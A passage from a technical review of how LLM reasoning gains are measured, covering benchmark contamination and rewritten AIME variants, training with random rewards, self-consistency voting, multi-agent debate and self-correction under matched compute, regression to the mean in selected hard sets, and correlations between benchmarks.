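| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

Beyond-AIME is the stronger control because its problems are at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems, but far fewer people use it. If rewriting made hard problems harder, or if the answer programs were often wrong, scores should have fallen there too. They fell by only about one point, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 0.9. The procedure itself is therefore unlikely to explain the drops of 7 and 14 points. GPT-5 never produced a valid template for 11 of the 100 problems, so their "variants" only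 restated the originals, but excluding them changes the drop only to about 1.2 points. GSM8K is a weaker control because these models would solve nearly any version of its problems.

The difference between the two AIME years also suggests that familiarity played a part. The 2025 problems had circulated for less time, and scores on them fell half as much, although the variants changed the wording and numbers by similar amounts. The drops were 12.8 points for 2024 and 6.9 for 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants instead, and 15.1 and 6.3 when Claude Opus 4.6 did.

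The drop in all 16 models' scores is weaker evidence than 16 independent drops would be, because every model answered the same variants of the same 30 problems. If a few variants were much harder than their originals, every model's score would fall. A 14-point fall on AIME equals only about four problems. The paper's confidence intervals account for variation between models but not for the choice of problems. Repeating the test with variants by other writers makes it less likely that an unlucky set explains the drop, but all three sets are based on the same 60 problems.

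Some original problems may also contain special numbers that make them easier. In one failure that Cheng and colleagues describe, the original problem had a square grid and the variant did not, but the model still treated the grid as square. It may have remembered the original solution, or the general case may be harder. Beyond-AIME presumably has some problems with such numbers too, and its scores barely changed, so familiarity remains the better explanation for most of the drop.

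Familiarity with old problems can distort the ranking of models. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth place on the original AIME 2024 problems but came twelfth on the variants, and MiniMax M2 scored 29 points lower on the variants than on the originals. Familiarity is less likely to distort a test of a method, because the baseline and the trained model memorized the same material in pretraining. It biases the measured gain only if the method changes how well the model uses what it memorized. Experiments with random rewards suggest that this can happen.

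### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The paper gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random instead of checking it.

The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards (28.8 in the version that Chandak and colleagues audited). Rewarding answers that matched a chosen wrong answer added 24.1 points, and rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, added 13.8.

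GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. When rewards are random, if most rewarded answers are right, most penalised answers are right too, and the effects should cancel. So a majority of right answers among those rewarded doesn't seem to explain why random rewards work.

Random rewards seldom helped Llama 3 or OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the model gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, rewards other than correct ones changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

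Part of the MATH-500 gain comes from a low baseline, as the retests suggested. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4 percent, about 15 points below the score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4 percent without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a companion post, reports a prompt that beats the default by 19.4 points on the same test. Changing the prompt can therefore produce most of the gain that random rewards produced.

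Even when the baseline is low, the score may rise because a better prompt brings out reasoning the model could already do, or because it helps the model recall answers.

### Completing problems from part of their text

Wu and colleagues tested directly whether models had memorized the problems by giving them the first 60 percent of each one and letting them continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

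| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, even though the truncated text often left out the question. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4 percent correctly. Qwen's training data very likely contained many of the problems. LIMR, which gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025, started from a model that could complete six of the thirty 2024 problems word for word and none of the 2025 problems.

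When the prompt includes most of a problem, a model can sometimes complete the rest without having memorised it, because contest problems often end in predictable ways. Given 80 percent of each problem, Llama-3.1-8B completed three of the thirty AIME 2025 problems exactly, although Meta released the model months before that contest. The test can also miss memorisation, because a model may have memorised a solution or an answer but not the exact wording of the question.

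The model had memorised MATH-500. To test whether random rewards work through memory, Wu and colleagues trained it on RandomCalculation, randomly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step calculations. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards produced at best small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

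Their experiment changed more than how familiar the problems were. The answers are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the "correct" reward and the test score both used the same partial credit for close answers. The training problems were also arithmetic, whereas Shao and colleagues used contest-style problems. Evaluating a long expression requires little skill at turning word problems into equations. The results show that random rewards don't improve everything Qwen is good at, but they don't show whether random rewards would help with new contest problems.

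### Memory, clipping or prior skill

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR with faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations for the Qwen results: contamination, a bias in GRPO, and the strength of the model. It calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized answers. During training with incorrect rewards, the model became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting problem and answer together. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan, Li and colleagues also copied the activity of single layers from the trained model into the original one, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorized answers.

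However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it had learned to solve by better reasoning. Their experiments may well locate what changed in the model, but their definition assumes much of what they needed to prove.

The results on the Minerva benchmark are also hard to explain by memory. Yan and colleagues chose Minerva as one of their two contaminated test sets because false rewards changed its scores so much. But in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the 272 Minerva problems. Either the model remembers Minerva in a form that the completion test misses, or a large gain doesn't require memory.

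Shao and colleagues suggested in 2025 that clipping, a part of GRPO, might be responsible, and the abstract of their 2026 revision presents it as the explanation. Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With the usual setting, once the probability has risen to 1.2 times its old value or fallen to 0.8 times, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further in the same direction. Under random rewards, pushes up and down would otherwise cancel, so ignoring some of them leaves a pull back towards the old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, this pull can act in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, so the pull on it can only be upward. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

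Clipping strengthens tokens that a model is already likely to produce. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these include Python code, which it writes as part of its reasoning but cannot run. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, neither the amount of code nor the score rose in the same way over 650 training steps, although some unclipped runs improved by chance. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping strengthens likely tokens, but they think that on MATH-500 those tokens belong to memorised answers.

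In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the main term in the training update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks, because it compares only the typical sizes of the two terms. Under random rewards the main term has no consistent direction, so a smaller term that always pushes in the same direction can matter more after hundreds of steps. The conflicting experiments are a bigger problem, but single runs vary so much under random rewards that a few unusual ones in either study could have caused the conflict.

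Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on R1's solutions, improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, even though it may be contaminated too. But they measured this on MATH-500, where they acknowledge that both R1 and the Llama model it was used to train show signs of contamination. The results show that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but they do not rule out memorization of the test problems.

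Their theory also falls short of explaining a gain. If n of a group of G answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

n(G − n) / G

units of encouragement compared with accurate rewards. With 16 answers, the cost is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, which fits the idea that strong models suffer less. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. And accurate rewards would have given the correct answers exactly n(G − n)/G units, so on average random rewards give them no encouragement at all. The theory can explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but something else must produce the improvement.

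Tests without known leaks give better evidence for prior skill. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the Operation questions of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark meant to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of these questions when given part of the text. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 53.6 percent, while correct rewards raised it to 82.4 percent. An instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60.4 to 69.2 percent with random rewards and to 76.0 percent with correct ones.

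Answer format probably explains some of this. Rewarding the right format, regardless of the answer, added 8.4 points for Llama, almost as much as the 8.8 from random rewards. For Qwen, it added 10.0 points, compared with 26.4 from random rewards, so format explains Qwen's gain less fully.

Random rewards mostly lowered scores or left them unchanged where the models were weak. Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 45.2 to 32.7 percent. That starting score was higher than its 27.2 percent on the Operation questions, so an ordinary baseline score doesn't predict where random rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* instead judges skill by how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. Qwen still gained 8.7 points on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the paper classes it as weak.

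In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of the model. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on curated, more task-focused data. They then trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, and tested them on newly generated grade-school problems.

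The later version gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs with answers it had written itself, and the earlier version gained 2.9 with the same answers. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. A chance surplus of rewarded correct answers can't explain the difference between the versions, because both received the same rewards for the same answers. Leaked test answers can't explain it either, because the problems were new. The gains varied greatly between runs, though. The best run took the later version from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, so most of the others must have gained far less.

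In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the score from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent. Random tokens could hardly have taught the model mathematics, so some runs probably happened to strengthen a way of answering that used skills it already had.

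Together, the studies make it fairly clear that random rewards can raise scores without memorised answers, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorised much of MATH-500. They don't establish how much of the 21.4-point gain came from memory, because the cleanest evidence against leakage comes from other models and other tests. A more direct experiment would be to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and compare its gains on MATH-500 with its gains on the same problems with new numbers. Memorised answers would be wrong on the changed problems, but a habit of writing code would still help. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which counts against simple recall of answers. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories.

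Whichever explanation is right, a large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a new training signal is useful, because a signal with no information can also produce a large gain.

### Weaknesses of the design

Old and new problems never match perfectly in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues think GSM1k may be slightly easier than GSM8K, and some Claude models scored higher on it. If GSM1k is easier, the drops they report slightly understate the models' familiarity with GSM8K. They estimated difficulty by counting solution steps, which is a rough guide even for grade-school problems and would be a poor one for contest problems. A mismatch matters less when comparing gains, because it affects the baseline and the trained model alike, unless it pushes one of their scores towards the ceiling or the floor.

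A matched set also tends to share the old benchmark's format. Zhang and colleagues gave every model five worked examples from GSM8K before each question and took the last number in its response as the answer. A model that had learned to end its responses with the answer would keep that advantage on GSM1k, and a method that taught models to do this would raise scores on the new problems without improving reasoning. Yan and colleagues suspect something similar on LiveMathBench, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B made a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

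Generated problems can test a narrower skill than the originals. The variants in *VeRA* keep the computation and change only the details, so a memorised procedure may be enough to solve them, as with generated Sudokus. The drop in score on the variants therefore measures familiarity with particular problems but is a poor measure of familiarity with their type.

Requiring a program that computes the answer also limits the kinds of problems that can be written. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write harder versions of problems from AMO-Bench, an olympiad set, but the models' average score rose from 31.8 percent on the originals to 44.6 percent on the new versions. The originals had been selected because strong models failed them, so some of the rise was to be expected. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that when answers must be computable, problems that depend on insight tend to become cases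 that a model can solve by checking every possibility.

People can write new problems that call for new ideas, but this is slow and the problems don't stay new. Of the 2,108 problems that annotators wrote for GSM1k, 1,205 reached the final set. Zhang and colleagues kept those private at first and promised to release them by June 2025. Once such a set is public, models can train on it as they did on GSM8K.

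## Debate, self-correction and repeated sampling on easy and hard questions

Using new problems prevents models from relying on memorised answers, but a method can still have an unfair advantage if it uses more computation. Self-consistency, multi-agent debate and self-correction all make a model generate more text per question, often many times more than the baseline.

### How the methods work

Self-consistency is another name for repeated sampling with a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early test with Google's PaLM-540B, in which a vote over 40 answers raised the GSM8K score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

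Sampling a model many times and taking the most common answer works when its wrong answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the right answer will almost always win a large vote. But if one wrong answer turns up 40 percent of the time, it will almost always win, and the chance of being right falls from 30 percent to nearly zero. With two possible answers, taking nine votes raises a 60 percent chance of being right to 73 percent and lowers a 40 percent chance to 27 percent.

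Voting can therefore lower the score on a hard test if the most common answer to many of its questions is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models' performance on most hard science problems.

In multi-agent debate, the models (agents) usually revise their answers over two or three rounds, and a vote over their last answers decides the final answer. In self-correction, a single model reviews its own answer and tries again without outside help.

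### Early gains and their baselines

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran a debate method with three GPT-3.5 agents. They used all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, whereas the original experiment had used 100. They compared debate with voting over the same number of answers.

| Answers generated | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
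| 1 | 76.7% | — |
| 3 | 82.5% | — |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate that generated nine answers in total scored 6.3 points higher than a single answer and 0.5 points higher than a vote among three answers, but 5.2 points lower than a vote among nine. The standard error of each score is about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.2-point gap. The original study compared debate only with a vote among three answers, one per agent, although each agent answers several times during a debate.

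Self-correction did worse. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent, and GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7 percent. But each question has five options, so replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the untried options for two rounds, with the same help, would have raised the score to about 88 percent.

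Huang and colleagues also found that one self-correction method's gain came from a poor first prompt. In a rerun with its original prompts, the method raised the score on a writing task with required content from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. Its review step gave the model clearer instructions than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 percent before any self-correction, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

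### What happens with stronger models

GPT-4 already scored 95.5 percent on GSM8K, which left no room for another gain of 17.9 points. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that with newer models the gains from voting level off after a few samples and sometimes turn into losses. It attributes the losses to noise on problems the model had already solved. That seems unlikely, because extra votes make the most common answer more likely to win. If the losses aren't due to chance, they probably come from questions where the most common answer is wrong.

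*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested this more directly by running the same models with and without written reasoning. Going from one sample to eight helped about three times as much without reasoning, for two reasons. On problems where the models made errors, reasoning made their wrong answers more alike, which weakens a vote that depends on wrong answers being scattered. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which made such problems 2.7 times rarer and left fewer errors to correct.

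Gains from debate and other multi-agent methods also shrink as the single agent's score rises. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of agents with tools on six benchmarks and, according to *PACE* (2026), found this pattern, with the gain becoming negative once the single agent scored above about 45 percent. A ceiling on scores can't explain the losses, because it can only reduce a gain to zero. The 45 percent threshold isn't general either, since debate has helped models that start well above it.

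### Debate compared with noise and isolated revision

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tried to separate the effect of reading other agents' arguments from the effect of answering again. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, each agent saw reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

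GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger, unusual numbers. MMLU-Hard consists of questions from five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The single-answer column shows results from one call to the model.

| Benchmark | Model | Single answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
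| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat self-correction, though it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read the others' messages. The extra tokens should have helped debate, so they can't be the reason for its lower scores.

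The largest gap between debate and self-correction is Ministral's on GSM-Hard. Its ten agents scored 27.7 percent by voting before they saw each other's responses. Debate reduced this to 20.7 percent, while self-correction raised it to 48.3 percent. During debate, agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading the others' responses. In 56 percent of the cases that self-correction solved and debate did not, most of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

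The smaller gaps are less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The paper reports p = 0.155 for Llama on GSM-Hard, but its table shows that self-correction was right in 20 disagreements and debate in 15, which gives a p-value of about 0.5. All the results except Qwen's on GSM-Hard also come from only 100 questions, repeated three times.

The first prompt was again restrictive, allowing the models at most four lines, so the large gains from self-correction may not contradict Huang and colleagues. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let a single Qwen2.5-7B work at length and check itself, it scored 43.5 percent on GSM-Hard, compared with 25.6 percent for the short answer. One better-prompted answer therefore achieved about half of the 35-point gain from self-correction, with about an eighth of the tokens. For Ministral, however, the longer prompt lowered the score to 18.7 percent.

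The output limit also affected the results. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard with 350 tokens per answer, Ministral scored 40.7 percent with debate and 67.0 percent with self-correction. By the last round of debate, 82 percent of its answers broke off before the final line. With 1,024 tokens per answer, the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3, which suggests that most of debate's apparent failure under the shorter limit came from cut-off answers.

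Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried stronger models. Debate added 33.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B's single-answer score on GSM-Hard but only 7.1 to Qwen2.5-32B's, which started at 51.5 percent. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, started at 70.0 percent and reached 73.0 with voting, 72.0 with debate and 73.6 with self-correction. On MMLU-Hard it did best with debate, scoring 90 percent compared with 86 for voting, a difference of only four questions in a hundred.

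Some newer models hardly change their answers in a debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but the models ended with the option they started with in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons. These questions have no right answers, so the study can't show whether debate improves accuracy, and models may change their answers more readily on arithmetic. But if models keep their first answers, a vote after a debate will give nearly the same result as a vote before it.

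### Equal limits and equal cost

Researchers can match the compute of two methods by the number of answers, the number of tokens written, or the total number of tokens read and written. The choice matters for debate because the agents read many tokens. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate on 23 models, with three agents over three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonSenseQA, but had no advantage over a vote of nine answers. Debate and the vote wrote about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when tokens read were included.

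*Think More or Read More?* (2026) turns this cost into a formal argument. Suppose a model can handle W tokens per question, and the question and other fixed text take up F of them. If each of n agents reads messages of m tokens from the others, the room left for its own reasoning is

room = W − F − (n − 1)m

An agent that reads no messages has W − F of space for reasoning. If more space never lowers accuracy, debate can beat a vote over independent answers only if its messages raise accuracy by more than the lost reasoning space lowers it. The proof doesn't rule this out.

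In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited every method to 960 output tokens per question. A single answer could use all 960, three voting answers could use 320 each, and a debate between two agents and a moderator split the 960 across seven short turns. Answering a MuSiQue question requires several linked facts.

| Benchmark | Model | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate |
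|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate had the best score only for Llama on MuSiQue. There it got 47 questions right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate also used more tokens than the vote, although the methods had equal token limits. Depending on the model, the median on MuSiQue was 26 to 117 tokens for the vote and 422 to 518 for debate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes any win for debate hard to interpret.

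On GSM8K, Llama's debate score was probably low because its agents had at most 192 tokens for a first answer. Ministral's vote scored poorly because its samples contained bad arithmetic and missing answers. Hu and colleagues suspect that the randomness setting was too high for this model. Ministral's debate score was 4.6 points above its vote but 11.4 points below a single answer. Comparing debate only with the vote, even at equal compute, would have made debate look like an improvement.

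### A method that helps more on contest problems

Some methods show larger gains on harder tests. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and justify it afterwards. The baseline also answered directly, without written reasoning. The justification comes too late to help the model work out the answer, but the instruction may change how the model produces it.

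Across 13 models, the average relative gain was about 25 percent on the AMC contests, 23 percent on HMMT (a harder contest run by Harvard and MIT students) and 1 percent on GSM8K. Relative gains look large when the baseline is low, so the table gives the average gains in points for the ten open models.

| Benchmark | Average baseline | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.2% | +0.1 |
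| AMC 8 | 15.4% | +4.5 |
| AMC 10 | 14.3% | +3.3 |
| AMC 12 | 10.0% | +2.0 |
| HMMT (February) | 4.3% | +0.9 |
| HMMT (November) | 5.2% | +1.1 |

Sin and colleagues suggest that GSM8K leaves less room for improvement. This doesn't fit the post-reasoning study well, because its baselines on GSM8K ran from 11 to 61 percent, and a model that scores 27 percent has plenty of room to improve. The explanation would work better for models that write out their reasoning, since many of them score about 95 percent. It also fits *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, where debate had no effect on simple arithmetic that the models already got right.

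The type of problem may explain the difference better, though the study doesn't test this. A GSM8K problem takes several calculations in a row, and a promise to justify the answer later gives the model nowhere to write the intermediate results. The form of some contest problems may suggest the answer, which would let the instruction help.

Post-reasoning adds fewer points on the harder contests. Most of this decline looks like a floor effect, because average scores rise by 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds on every contest. The results show that post-reasoning helps with contest problems and barely helps with GSM8K, but they don't show that it helps more as difficulty increases.

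### Hard questions chosen because the baseline failed

Researchers sometimes build a hard set from the questions that the baseline got wrong. A method can then show a large gain on this set even if it is no better than the baseline. The baseline got those questions wrong partly because they are hard and partly because of bad luck, which won't repeat on a second try. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

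Suppose a model takes a test with 1,000 questions. It solves 600 of them 90 percent of the time and the other 400 30 percent of the time, so its true score is 66 percent. In one run it will fail about 60 of the easier questions and 280 of the harder ones. A researcher keeps these 340 as a hard set and tests a "method" that only runs the same model again.

The second run solves 90 percent of the 60 and 30 percent of the 280, which is 138 questions. The score on the hard set rises from 0 to 41 percent, and a researcher who looked only at that set would report this as a gain, although the method does nothing. On the 660 questions that the model solved the first time, the score falls from 100 to 79 percent. Over the whole test, it is still 66 percent.

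Choosing the questions by a majority of several answers reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the researcher keeps questions on which at least two of three answers were wrong, and the model then answers each one three more times, most of the new answers to a question would be right about 25 percent of the time. Selecting the questions with one set of runs and measuring the baseline with another removes the error. In the example, a new baseline run would also score 41 percent, and the gain would disappear.

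*Remember and Reweight* (2026) compares R²-MAD, a form of debate with a memory and confidence weights, with other debate methods on such a selected set, made up of questions that most agents in standard debate initially got wrong. The comparison with standard debate is fair if both methods start from the same first answers. If R²-MAD starts from new ones, some of its advantage on these questions is regression to the mean.

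The same problem affects the most promising result for debate in the study by Hu and colleagues. On the 74 MuSiQue questions where Llama's three voting answers all differed, voting scored 16 percent and debate scored 35 percent. But when three answers differ, at most one can be right, and voting gives no reason to choose it over the others. If Llama answered the same questions three more times, its answers would sometimes agree, and voting would probably score above 16 percent. Part of the 19-point gap therefore comes from how Hu and colleagues chose the questions.

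### The case for debate between different models

Majority voting can't correct the answer to a question that nearly every sample gets wrong, but debate can. In Hu and colleagues' data for Llama, debate corrected 17 cases in which all three votes had agreed on a wrong answer, and more votes would probably not have changed many of them. However, debate also changed 18 unanimous right answers to wrong ones. Hu and colleagues report in their abstract that 66 percent of debate's corrections overturned unanimous wrong answers, but that figure also includes two-to-one votes, and their table gives 36 percent for unanimous votes alone.

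Defenders of debate expect it to work better when the agents are different models, because copies of one model make the same mistakes. Some evidence supports this. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. *WISE* (2025) reports that debate in mixed groups of multimodal models gained clearly more than self-consistency and other ways of combining answers that used similar amounts of compute.

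*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain on GPQA. Three models competed for each role in the debate, such as the side that attacks an answer, and scored one another's attempts. The best version reached 66.3 percent, compared with 44.4 for a single Claude 3.5 model and 60.3 for the best random assignment of models to roles. However, the results don't include a vote using the same amount of compute, and assigning the roles takes nine attempts and 27 scores per question before the debate begins.

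A mixed group of models also has to beat its best member working alone. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested a group with one copy each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On MMLU, the group scored 57.8 percent by voting and 63.4 percent after debate, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent. On CommonSenseQA, debate scored lower than a vote over the first answers in all ten groups they tested, including those made up of copies of a single model.

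The best result for debate comes from Bertalanič and Fortuna. Five copies of Llama and five of Ministral scored 62.0 percent on GSM-Hard after debating. The same mixed team scored 50.0 percent with self-correction, which takes less compute, and teams made up of only one of the two models never scored above 48.3 percent under any condition. But the result comes from one run of 100 questions, the same team did worse with debate than with self-correction on MMLU-Hard, and a mixed team of Qwen and Llama scored lower than Qwen alone on both benchmarks. The experiment is worth repeating on a larger scale.

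Debate needs a different test when it is used to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Extra votes by the judge could not replace debate there, because the judge would still lack the information in the article. The study's results were mixed on tasks without this information gap.

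## What correlations between benchmarks say about transfer

Testing a method on many hard benchmarks is expensive. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a cheap older test might be enough to predict how a model will do on a hard new one.

Correlations between benchmarks work quite well for ranking models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying dimensions capture most of the variation in a table of published scores with 84 rows and 133 columns, and used them to predict missing scores. However, the predictions are unreliable for models with no close neighbour in the table, which may include models trained with an unusual new method.

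Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from July 2026 that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had collected with a single harness. The main sample was 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Zhu then predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81 percent.

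This success comes partly from newer models being better at almost everything. Release date and model scale alone explained 46 percent of the variation. They help rank models released months apart, but they don't help judge a method, because the method and its baseline use the same model.

### The general factor

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of the variation in a table of scores a single number per model can capture. The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. PCA first rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each later component is defined the same way, but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

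If all the benchmarks correlate positively, the first component usually works much like an average of the scores, and researchers call it the general factor. When every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the total variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 81 percent, close to the 79.4 percent that Zhu found. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would give 8 percent for twelve benchmarks and 50 percent for two, so a large share means little when there are few benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related technique on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation.

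A general factor summarises scores, but even a strong one doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability for a method to improve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models may do well on the same tests simply because their training data overlap.

PCA also mixes variation shared across benchmarks with variation specific to each one. Factor analysis, a related method, estimates the two separately. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer factor analysis for estimating capabilities, since quirks such as one benchmark's required output format need not distort the estimate.

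### A correlation of 0.9 without transfer

Suppose models' scores on two benchmarks follow these rules:

first benchmark = 50 + 9G + 3A

second benchmark = 50 + 9G + 3B

G is general ability, A is skill that helps only on the first benchmark, and B is skill that helps only on the second. Across models, the three vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of each score is 9² + 3² = 90, and the covariance is 9² = 81, so the correlation is 81/90, or 0.9.

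If a method raises A by 2 and changes nothing else, the model gains 6 points on the first benchmark and none on the second. A researcher relying on the correlation would have predicted a gain of 5.4 points on the second. That prediction would be right, on average, for a different model that scored 6 points higher on the first benchmark, because most differences between models come from G. But a method's effect on a model need not resemble the usual differences between models.

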